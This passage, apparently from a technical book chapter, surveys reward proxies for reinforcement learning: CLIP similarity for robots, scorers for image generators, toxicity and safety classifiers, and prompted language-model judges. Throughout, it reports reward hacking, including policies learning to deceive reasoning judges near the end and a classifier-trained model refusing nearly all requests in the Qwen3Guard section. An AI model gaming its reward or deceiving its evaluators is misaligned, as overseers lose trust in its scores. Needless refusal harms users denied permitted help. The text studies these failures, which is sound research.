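*NOVER* gives the clearest report of reward hacking. With only the rank-based reward and a reward for correct formatting, some runs produced ever longer, garbled reasoning. In others, the policy almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the name of the subject. These failures occurred when a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring, so separating the scorer from the policy doesn't reliably prevent them. As the policy changed, the frozen copy scored its reasoning less accurately.

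The length adjustment may have contributed to the runaway reasoning. The method divides the log-probabilities by 1 + log(length of the reasoning) before computing perplexity. For a reference answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, the adjusted perplexity is 1.35 after 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. Padding therefore improves an attempt's rank even if it doesn't make the reference answer more probable.

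Three changes stopped the failures. The scoring copy moved a tenth of the way towards the current policy every 100 steps, attempts with broken formatting got no reward, and an attempt earned a bonus for each other attempt that had both longer reasoning and higher perplexity. With all three, training ran for more than 200,000 steps without either failure. The evidence is that the reasoning kept a sensible length and the attempts stayed varied, but neither of these would reveal a slow loss of accuracy.

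## Image-text similarity as a reward for robots and image generators

Image-text similarity needs only a sentence describing what the picture should show, whereas word overlap, embedding similarity and likelihood all need a reference answer, which a robot's pose or a new picture rarely has. In 2023 a simulated robot learned to kneel and do the splits from this score alone. But the score is too noisy for many harder tasks, and several later methods add it to another reward or use it only for pretraining. Image generators trained on automatic scores often produce garish, distorted or repetitive pictures. Scorers trained on human preferences measure more of what people like, but generators have learned to exploit them too.

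### From CLIP to a reward

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Both output lists of numbers of the same length, so cosine similarity can compare a picture with a sentence just as it compares two texts. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images so that each image would have a high similarity to its own caption and a low similarity to other captions.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as the only reward for training robots in simulation. At each step, the simulator draws the scene, and the policy receives

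reward = cos(picture of the current state, description of the task)

For kneeling, the whole description was "a humanoid robot kneeling".

A picture's embedding also reflects things unrelated to the task, such as the background. An optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, reduces their influence with a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let p be the point nearest to s on the straight line through b and g. The corrected reward is

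reward = 1 − ½ × |α × p + (1 − α) × s − g|²

With α = 0, this equals ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the picture's position along the line matters. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, the third of which reflects only the background, with the baseline at (1, 0, 0) and the goal at (0.6, 0.8, 0):

| Picture | Embedding | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, plain background | (1, 0, 0) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
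| Kneeling, busy background | (0.30, 0.40, 0.87) | 0.500 | 0.975 |

Plain similarity scores the standing robot higher because the busy background makes the picture of the kneeling robot less similar to the goal. The correction ignores the background and scores the kneeling robot higher. Pappone and colleagues subtracted an average text for a similar purpose with written answers.

### Poles, cars and a kneeling robot

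Rocamonde and colleagues started with two standard control problems that have a known true reward. In CartPole, a cart moves to keep a pole upright, and in MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill. CLIP-trained policies solved both 100% of the time for most values of α, but MountainCar worked only after the researchers added realistic textures to its plain graphics. They also removed CartPole's rule that ends an episode when the pole falls. With that rule, any constant positive reward would teach balancing, because longer episodes collect more reward.

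The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses. The simulator has a hand-written reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but none for the other seven. A person watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits reached 100%. Standing with hands on hips reached 64%, and standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%. The robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. The other two poses look much like standing, and CLIP probably can't distinguish them from it. Goal-baseline regularization didn't solve any of the three.

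Tests on the kneeling task show how much the result depended on the CLIP model and the graphics:

| CLIP model | Textures | Camera | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50, ViT-L-14 or ViT-H-14 | Realistic | Adjusted | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 (largest) | Original | Original | 36% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | Realistic | Original | 91% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | Realistic | Adjusted | 100% |

The jump from 0% to 100% would have been hard to predict without training a policy. The researchers measured how well each model's reward separated kneeling from other poses in pictures that a person had labelled. They used EPIC distance, which for tasks like this one equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. This distance fell smoothly as model size increased. This is another case in which agreement on fixed data predicted training results poorly.

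One of the researchers did the labelling, and the model-size comparison covers one pose and two training runs per model. The study is good evidence that CLIP can replace a hand-written reward for a static pose, but it included no reward model trained on human comparisons, so it does not show how much better one would have been.

A team at Google DeepMind got similar results with a stricter version of the reward. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared each picture with the intended goal and with a fixed set of other goals, and converted the similarities into probabilities:

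P(goal) = exp(similarity to goal / τ) / sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all goals

If this probability passed a threshold, the policy got a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise, the reward was 0. Small differences in similarity can change the probability a lot. For example, with a hypothetical τ of 0.01 and only one alternative, similarities of 0.30 for the goal and 0.25 for the alternative would give the goal a probability of 99%.

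The policies learned to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. Their true success rose with the CLIP reward but stayed below it, and the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. The threshold probably helped, since a policy gains nothing by raising the similarity far above it. Larger CLIP models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, again gave better policies. Descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open [app]".

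### Movement and false positives

A single picture can't show whether a robot is running or just holding a runner's pose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, point out that a policy rewarded for image similarity will keep returning to the pose that best matches "running". They used a frozen video-text model instead, filmed the robot from four sides, and trained a small network f to predict from joint positions and other state data which behaviour matched the description better. The training labels came from the video model, not from people. The reward is then

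task reward + w × average of log σ(f(current state) − f(reference state))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and the reference states come from the best-matching videos so far. The extra term has a strong effect on poor behaviour and less on good behaviour. According to the paper, it vanishes once the robot matches the reference videos, but by this formula the incentive to raise f further is still half its maximum at that point. The method beat Rocamonde and colleagues' on a set of 19 movement and manipulation tasks.

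Rewarding a failure as a success is a more general problem. In experiments in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), these false positives harmed learning more than missed successes did. To reduce them, the paper sets a similarity threshold using known successes and gives the reward only once, so a policy can't keep collecting it for a state that merely looks right. *MARVL* (2026) still describes CLIP rewards as too insensitive to fine physical detail to guide robotic manipulation, and finds that goal-baseline regularization adapts poorly to complex tasks.

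Newer and much larger models also make these mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built to judge robots' progress, gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer. It gave 5 out of 5 to another robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged.

### Reward-Zero and the sense of progress

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use CLIP to estimate how far a robot has got with a task. Their progress score is

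Φ = 0.7 × similarity(current picture, goal text) − 0.3 × similarity(current picture, first picture)

The subtracted part encourages the robot to move away from its starting state. To test the score, the researchers took four pictures from each of six successful episodes, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. Φ rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one picture to the next. The scores from the best alternatives rose in 12. These alternatives used a language model with 3 billion parameters to caption each picture and a text embedding model to compare the caption with the goal.

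That one-step lead is too small to mean anything, and random guessing would get at least 13 of 18 steps right about 5% of the time. Φ rose through the whole episode in only two of the six cases. Φ also subtracts a penalty for similarity to the first picture, which makes the test easier. The first picture's similarity to itself is 1, so the penalty starts at its highest and falls with almost any change. If the second picture has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, Φ rises by 0.015 even if the robot is no closer to its goal, and the test required a rise of only 0.001. Six of the 18 steps start from the first picture, and so do the six direct jumps from 0% to 100%, all of which Φ detected. The test included no failed attempts.

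CLIP has a much clearer advantage in speed. It took about 5 milliseconds per picture, while captioning took about 2 seconds, which is 400 times as long, and training may take millions of steps. CLIP is clearly weak with small objects. When the task is to insert a peg into a hole, the peg is about 7 pixels wide in the picture CLIP receives, and CLIP processes pictures in patches 32 pixels wide.

Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero to a hand-written task reward and trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A four-legged robot learned to reach a target faster and more reliably with Reward-Zero than without it.

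Adding rewards for progress is called shaping. It provably leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus at each step is only the change in a progress score (with later scores discounted in the same way as later rewards), because the bonuses then cancel out over time. Reward-Zero also includes a completion bonus, which this guarantee doesn't cover because a robot could collect it repeatedly by staying near the goal. In practice, the completion bonus may have very little effect. By default it switches on around Φ = 0.7, but CLIP similarity between a picture and a matching description is usually around 0.3, so Φ would stay far below 0.7 unless the scores are rescaled.

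### Using the noisy reward only for pretraining

Another way to limit the damage is to stop using the similarity reward before the policy learns its final task. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) plotted three image- or video-text scores over expert demonstrations of robot tasks. A useful reward would rise steadily as the expert progressed, but all three scores fluctuated. The researchers concluded that a policy trained on these scores alone was unlikely to learn stable behaviour.

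They therefore used one of the scores to encourage a robot arm to explore. During pretraining, the arm received many instructions about randomly chosen objects, and its reward was

0.9 × novelty + 0.1 × similarity to the instruction

Novelty was high when the robot's predictions of what would happen next were uncertain. After pretraining, the researchers dropped both terms and trained the policy on a true task reward computed from the simulator. An error in the similarity score could therefore waste some pretraining time but couldn't change the final policy's goal.

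Policies pretrained this way consistently learned new tasks faster than those without pretraining. Most of that gain may have come from novelty, which had nine times the weight of similarity. Pretraining on novelty alone beat no pretraining on most tasks, and adding similarity made the results better or about the same. The method saves training time, but the final stage still requires a true reward, so it doesn't remove the need to specify the task.

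### Scorers for image generators

An image generator has many more ways to raise a score than a robot's policy does, because it controls every pixel, while the policy can only produce pictures of states that the robot's body can reach. Most current generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, and developers now train them with versions of GRPO.

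Several popular scorers are based on CLIP, so it is easy to confuse a training-free proxy with a trained reward model. CLIPScore is plain CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt. As *ReNO* (2024) explains, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPSv2) can use the same CLIP architecture, but their developers trained them further on human choices between pictures, with more than 500,000 choices for PickScore. ImageReward also learned from preferences but builds on a different image-text model. The LAION aesthetic predictor, described in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), rates a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. Other common rewards use an object detector to check that the picture contains the right objects, or text-recognition software (OCR) to check that written words are legible.

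### Oversaturation, artefacts and uniform style

An image generator develops different flaws depending on the reward used to train it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter generator on several rewards separately. Training on HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched the prompt less well, and the other measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. An object detector and a model trained to check pictures against prompts both led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower scores for visual quality. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly, and the colours stayed oversaturated.

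Every reward they tried also produced artefacts such as extra limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one had artefacts and the other didn't, and checked which one each scorer preferred. Ties count as half:

| Scorer | Preferred the picture without artefacts |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% |
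| HPS | 53% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (the researchers' own) | 80% |

HPS was barely better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor was worse. Plain CLIP wasn't part of the test.

A generator most easily develops a uniform style when its scorer ignores the prompt. In *PRDP* (2024), a generator trained on the aesthetic predictor without a KL penalty drew similar pictures for all 45 animals in its prompts. A generator trained by a method that included the penalty still drew the right animals.

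GRPO adds to the problem because it tends to amplify tiny differences between scores. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), both CLIP and HPSv2.1 give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt, so most of the generator's training optimizes for meaningless differences.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

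A KL penalty reduces reward hacking but also slows learning, because it limits good changes along with bad ones. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious. For each picture, it calculates the share of other pictures in the batch that the picture beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Penalising roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores was enough.

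GARDO also periodically moves the penalty's reference model closer to the current policy, and gives larger advantages to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. He and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained for 600 steps on legible text, and separately for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions. HPSv3 is a newer preference-trained scorer that they did not use in training.

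| Training | Score on trained task | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: none (starting model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Text: GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Text: GRPO with KL penalty* | 0.86 | 9.89 | 28.6 | 21.3 |
| Text: GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 28.7 | 21.6 |
| GenEval: none (starting model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| GenEval: GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
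| GenEval: GRPO with KL penalty* | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GenEval: GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

*Also without division by the standard deviation.

GARDO learned the training task almost as well as GRPO without a penalty, and avoided most of the damage. On GenEval, its HPSv3 score still fell slightly below the starting model's, while the ordinary KL penalty raised it. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, helped a little, raising HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 in the text run. All of these quality measures are automatic, so the results depend on other imperfect scorers. GARDO also needs two such scorers during training, including one trained on human preferences, so it requires preference data.

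### Artefact detectors and diversity rewards

Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward is an extra reward equal to the probability that a general vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They didn't retrain the model, but used about 200 example pictures to automatically improve the wording of the question. On WISE, a benchmark that rates pictures from 0 to 1, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered aesthetic quality from 0.61 to 0.55. Adding it to the object-detector reward raised both. The untrained generator scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics, so even the policies with artefacts had improved overall by this measure.

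*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses uniform style directly. The usual KL penalty for these generators compares the steps by which the old and new models remove noise, which only indirectly controls the finished pictures. The paper's method instead adjusts each picture's reward according to how that picture affects the whole set. One version gives a lower reward to a picture that closely resembles others made from the same prompt. Diversity was up to 29% higher than with the KL penalty at the same task reward. In one comparison on GenEval, a version that needs no image encoder increased diversity by 9% and training time by 7%.

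Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, survey many other remedies. ConsistentRFT, which generates training images at several levels of detail, reduced visual faults such as deformations by 49% and content errors such as missing objects by 38%. Adv-GRPO uses a discriminator as the reward, and people preferred its images in more than 70% of comparisons. The method's own paper, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), reports that it greatly reduced the hacking seen with PickScore and OCR rewards.

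### Whether preference-trained scorers resist better

Training a scorer on preferences makes it more useful, because plain CLIP measures whether a picture matches its prompt and largely ignores how good it looks. In He et al.'s GenEval run without a penalty, the pictures became noisy and blurred. Their HPSv3 score fell by 31%, but their CLIPScore rose slightly, so monitoring the run with plain CLIP would not have revealed the damage.

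*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of plain CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1 as rewards, using each to train the same generator. All three made pictures more realistic and detailed, but CLIP's improvement was limited. None led to visible reward hacking, which the paper attributes to its training method, so the comparison can't show which scorer is harder to exploit.

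Plain CLIP can also be a safe reward when optimisation is light. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adjusts how an image forms without retraining the generator. Using CLIPScore as the target gave the best results on a separate measure of prompt matching for all three generators tested, and other quality scores stayed competitive.

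Preference-trained scorers also fail under longer training. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares HPSv3 with a new scorer trained on the same preferences. Training a generator on the new scorer gave better pictures at all 18 checkpoints between steps 60 and 1,080, according to two language-model judges, but training on either scorer eventually produced stiff, front-facing people, invented details and a uniform style. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt described only a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, but a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person and still got a high score.

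More data hasn't removed the need for safeguards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a scorer on about 5 million human votes covering more than 100 image generators, but still combined it with separate scores for requested content and unwanted additions, and with a penalty for the kinds of reward hacking observed.

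## Toxicity classifiers and prompted judges

Toxicity classifiers, safety classifiers and prompted language models score text directly, without a reference answer. Each classifier measures a single quality, while a general language model can be prompted to rate almost any quality. Classifiers have sharply reduced harmful output, but some of the resulting models also produced worse text about minority groups or refused nearly every request. Prompted language models have a better record. In one direct comparison, people preferred a policy trained on a prompted model's ratings to one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same model's preferences.

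### Detoxification with a public classifier

Perspective API, a public service from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the probability that readers would find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. It was trained on online comments that people had labelled. A score of 0.9 means that this reaction is more likely than at 0.6, not that the comment is more offensive.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used classifiers to clean up a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They didn't use reinforcement learning. One method removed training documents with a Perspective score above a threshold, and the strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Another was a form of best-of-n, in which the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and a separate toxicity classifier chose among them. The table shows how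 often at least one of 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Choosing among four continuations | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the classifier was useful. But the raters increasingly disagreed with it about the texts it still flagged. After strong detoxification, most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 were false positives.

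The paper includes seven high-scoring texts from a heavily filtered model, among them a description of a beer and an advertisement for bass lessons. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. That fragment probably caused their high scores.

### Why the false alarms add up

Many other false alarms involved the names of minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those with a Perspective score above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring continuations. The share of high-scoring continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Part of this increase is expected, because filtering removes real insults faster than it removes false alarms. One of the researchers checked 50 of these texts and judged 34% toxic, 32% false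 alarms and 34% unclear.

Dialect has a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white users.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace these errors to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Also, many toxic comments attack minority groups, so a classifier learns to associate the groups' names with toxicity.

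These errors all push the model in the same direction, a property called error coherence in a later chapter, so they don't cancel out over thousands of prompts as random errors largely would. Suppose a classifier gives four harmless stories safety scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.90, and the last score is lower only because the story has a gay character. GRPO would turn these scores into advantages of 0.58 for the first three stories and −1.73 for the fourth. If this happens on many prompts, the policy learns to leave gay characters out. Filtering has a similar effect because it repeatedly removes harmless texts about the same groups.

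### What the detoxified models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage from filtering by how well the filtered models predicted ordinary text. With the strictest filter, perplexity rose by about 19% on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic, and about 2.5-fold on those it scored as most toxic. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

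The losses were uneven. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made it worse on those about women. Among four ethnic groups, performance fell most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Performance also fell more on African American English than on White-aligned English. Ordinary quality checks didn't reveal these losses, since human ratings of whether the continuations were comprehensible, grammatical and on topic changed by 4 points at most.

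The classifier was also misleading about the toxicity that remained after filtering. At least one continuation had a high Perspective score for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error. Filtering harder to close the gap in Perspective scores would have harmed the model's command of African American English for no benefit.

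Xu and colleagues found larger effects when they steered GPT-2 away from toxicity during generation. A method called PPLM raised its perplexity on non-toxic tweets 2.1-fold for White-aligned English and 4.3-fold for tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, GeDi, they could vary the strength of the steering. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high.

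### Safety classifiers as rewards

Newer safety classifiers are language models with billions of parameters, and developers have used them directly as rewards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such experiment with Qwen3-4B. The simplest reward was 1 if the classifier called both the policy's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A second version used a trained reward model for helpfulness, but capped the score at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer. Other models judged the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. These are the percentages for the policy's mode without visible reasoning:

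| Training | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Wins on Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Classifier only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Classifier, reward model and refusal penalty | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The policy trained only with the classifier learned to refuse almost everything, because all the training prompts were harmful and a refusal always earned the full reward. It's unclear whether the reported refusal rate covers all the test prompts or only the benign ones. Even if it covers all of them, and the policy refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused at least 64% of the benign ones. The problem barely showed on general benchmarks. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell by only one point.

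The second reward fixed the problem, but it used a trained reward model. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, managed without one. Jev is a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the answer would help someone cause harm. On the other 60% of prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the answer was a refusal. Another version added a helpfulness score from Jev on those other prompts. The researchers chose the wording of the helpfulness question using existing preference data, but they didn't train anything.

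The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages, with two runs of each method. HarmBench measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard measures how often it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. For the last column, another language model compared the answers with the starting model's.

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Needless refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Wins against starting model |
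|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Jev, rounded to 0 or 1 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Jev probability and helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| WildGuard probability | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |

Adding helpfulness gave the best result on harmful answers and was the only method that improved general quality. Needless refusals are harder to assess because their rate varied so much between runs. With WildGuard, an open classifier, the rate doubled in one run and fell by a third in the other. With the plain Jev reward on Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other, even though that reward penalised refusals on harmless prompts. The study shows that a ready-made judge can make a model safer, but not that it does so as well as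 a conventional reward model, because no policy was trained with one for comparison.

A classifier also reflects its developer's idea of what is unsafe. The Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter classifier, in its strict mode, had an F1 of 90.4 on the team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive responses. None of the seven classifiers from other developers scored above 46.5, and WildGuard scored 17.7. A team that used the Qwen classifier as a reward would probably get a model that avoids political subjects the other classifiers allow.

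### Harm that a classifier misses

Jev's confident errors were the opposite of Perspective's. On responses that people had already labelled, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, also missed 15 of those 30. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed only about three of them, so a second classifier is a weak check on the first.

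In the main Llama run with the probability reward, training didn't move the policy's harmful answers into this blind spot, though in principle it could have. As measured with Qwen3Guard, harm that Jev confidently missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Its share of the remaining harm grew, because training reduced the harm that Jev could detect more quickly than the harm it missed.

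When the same probabilities were rounded to 0 or 1, missed harm instead rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, although the HarmBench results still improved. All eight answers got the same score in 92% of groups with rounded rewards, compared with 70% to 75% with probabilities, and GRPO learned nothing from those groups. With WildGuard as the reward, missed harm did not change as measured by Qwen3Guard, but according to a second reference model it more than doubled in one of the two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

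These rates depend on the reference models, which are also fallible. Two people checked a sample of late responses from two other Llama runs. They judged only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged to be harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. Stronger models also missed most of the harmful responses that Jev missed. Of ten that Jev had confidently passed and the human audit labeled harmful, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5 each caught only one.

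### Asking a language model for a rating

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces human preference labels with a language model's. In the usual version, the language model compares pairs of answers and developers train a reward model on its choices. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also tested a direct version that skips the reward model. They asked the language model to rate a single answer from 1 to 10, and used its probability for each number to compute

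score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. Rescaling to a range from −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.36. Using the probabilities avoids many of the ties that whole-number ratings would produce.

The judge was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the study and the same size as the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the direct version to the SFT baseline 74% of the time. They preferred a policy trained with a reward model, which had learned from the same judge's labels, to the baseline 68% of the time. When raters compared the two policies head to head, they preferred the direct version 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

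The researchers suggest two reasons. A reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge it learned from, and it may become less accurate as the policy changes because it learned from the initial policy's answers. The direct version was also competitive with human feedback, since a policy trained with a reward model based on human labels beat the SFT baseline 73% of the time, though raters didn't compare the two policies with each other.

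For each of these policies, the researchers picked the final version from four candidates using a language-model judge and their own inspection. They also removed stray punctuation that the trained policies tended to add to the ends of summaries, which may have been a mild form of reward hacking. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a policy trained on the ratings for much longer without anyone checking it.

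### Prompted judges and reward models on fixed pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues also report pairwise agreement with human choices. The table gives the best prompt for PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model than the two reward models:

| Task | Prompted PaLM 2 Large | Reward model, human labels | Reward model, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
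| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The prompted model was tested on different pairs, and its summary pairs were easier because they included only cases where the human annotator was confident. It was clearly worse than the human-trained reward model on helpfulness and about equal to it elsewhere. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

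These differences didn't carry over to the trained policies. The reward models trained on AI labels agreed with people less often than those trained on human labels, but people liked the resulting policies just as much on summaries and helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, raters considered 88% of answers harmless from policies trained with AI labels and 76% from those trained with human labels.

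PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet a policy trained on its direct ratings performed well. One possible explanation is position bias, which affects comparisons but not ratings of a single answer. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position again 56% of the time.

A few examples can also adapt a judge without fine-tuning. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of preferences to steer a model's internal activations before it scores answers. This worked better than putting examples in the prompt, and it beat GPT-4o on a test of whether judges prefer answers that exploit known weaknesses. The test used fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't establish how reliable such a judge would be during training.

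### Better judgements and better policies

Recent experiments have also found that a more accurate judge isn't always a better reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions. A prompted judge checked each answer against criteria written for that question, either giving a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or rating it from 0 to 10. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

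With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. But training on the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO can learn from more groups. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a science benchmark.

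A larger judge sometimes made little difference. With true-or-false verdicts, Qwen3-1.7B's scores on all four benchmarks differed by at most 0.01 between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The smaller judge worked better when it gave its verdict before its explanation, which raised another policy's score on one science test from 0.302 to 0.346. When a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation may lead it to the wrong verdict.

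*RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same 40,500 human preferences. One gave each answer a score, and the other compared two answers in writing. The written comparisons were much more accurate on fixed pairs. But using the comparison model's probability of preferring an answer as the reward gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 31.4, hardly better than the 30.5 from the scoring model. After writing out its reasoning, the comparison model tended to be almost certain of its choice, so the probability barely reflected how much better one answer was. Rewarding each answer by how many of the policy's other answers it beat raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 36.4. The same method should work with a prompted judge, but comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 calls instead of 8.

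Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most serious warning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, so these judges count as reward models here. After fine-tuning, the judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the gold judge about as often as those that didn't, but policies trained with the non-reasoning judges soon showed reward hacking.

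Policies trained with the reasoning judges got high gold scores by learning a consistent strategy for deceiving the judges instead of doing what the user asked. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 were both fooled, even though they were stronger than the judge used in training. A prompted judge with no special training is unlikely to be harder to fool, so a developer can't rely on a second language model to detect this kind of reward hacking.

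### Position, length and style

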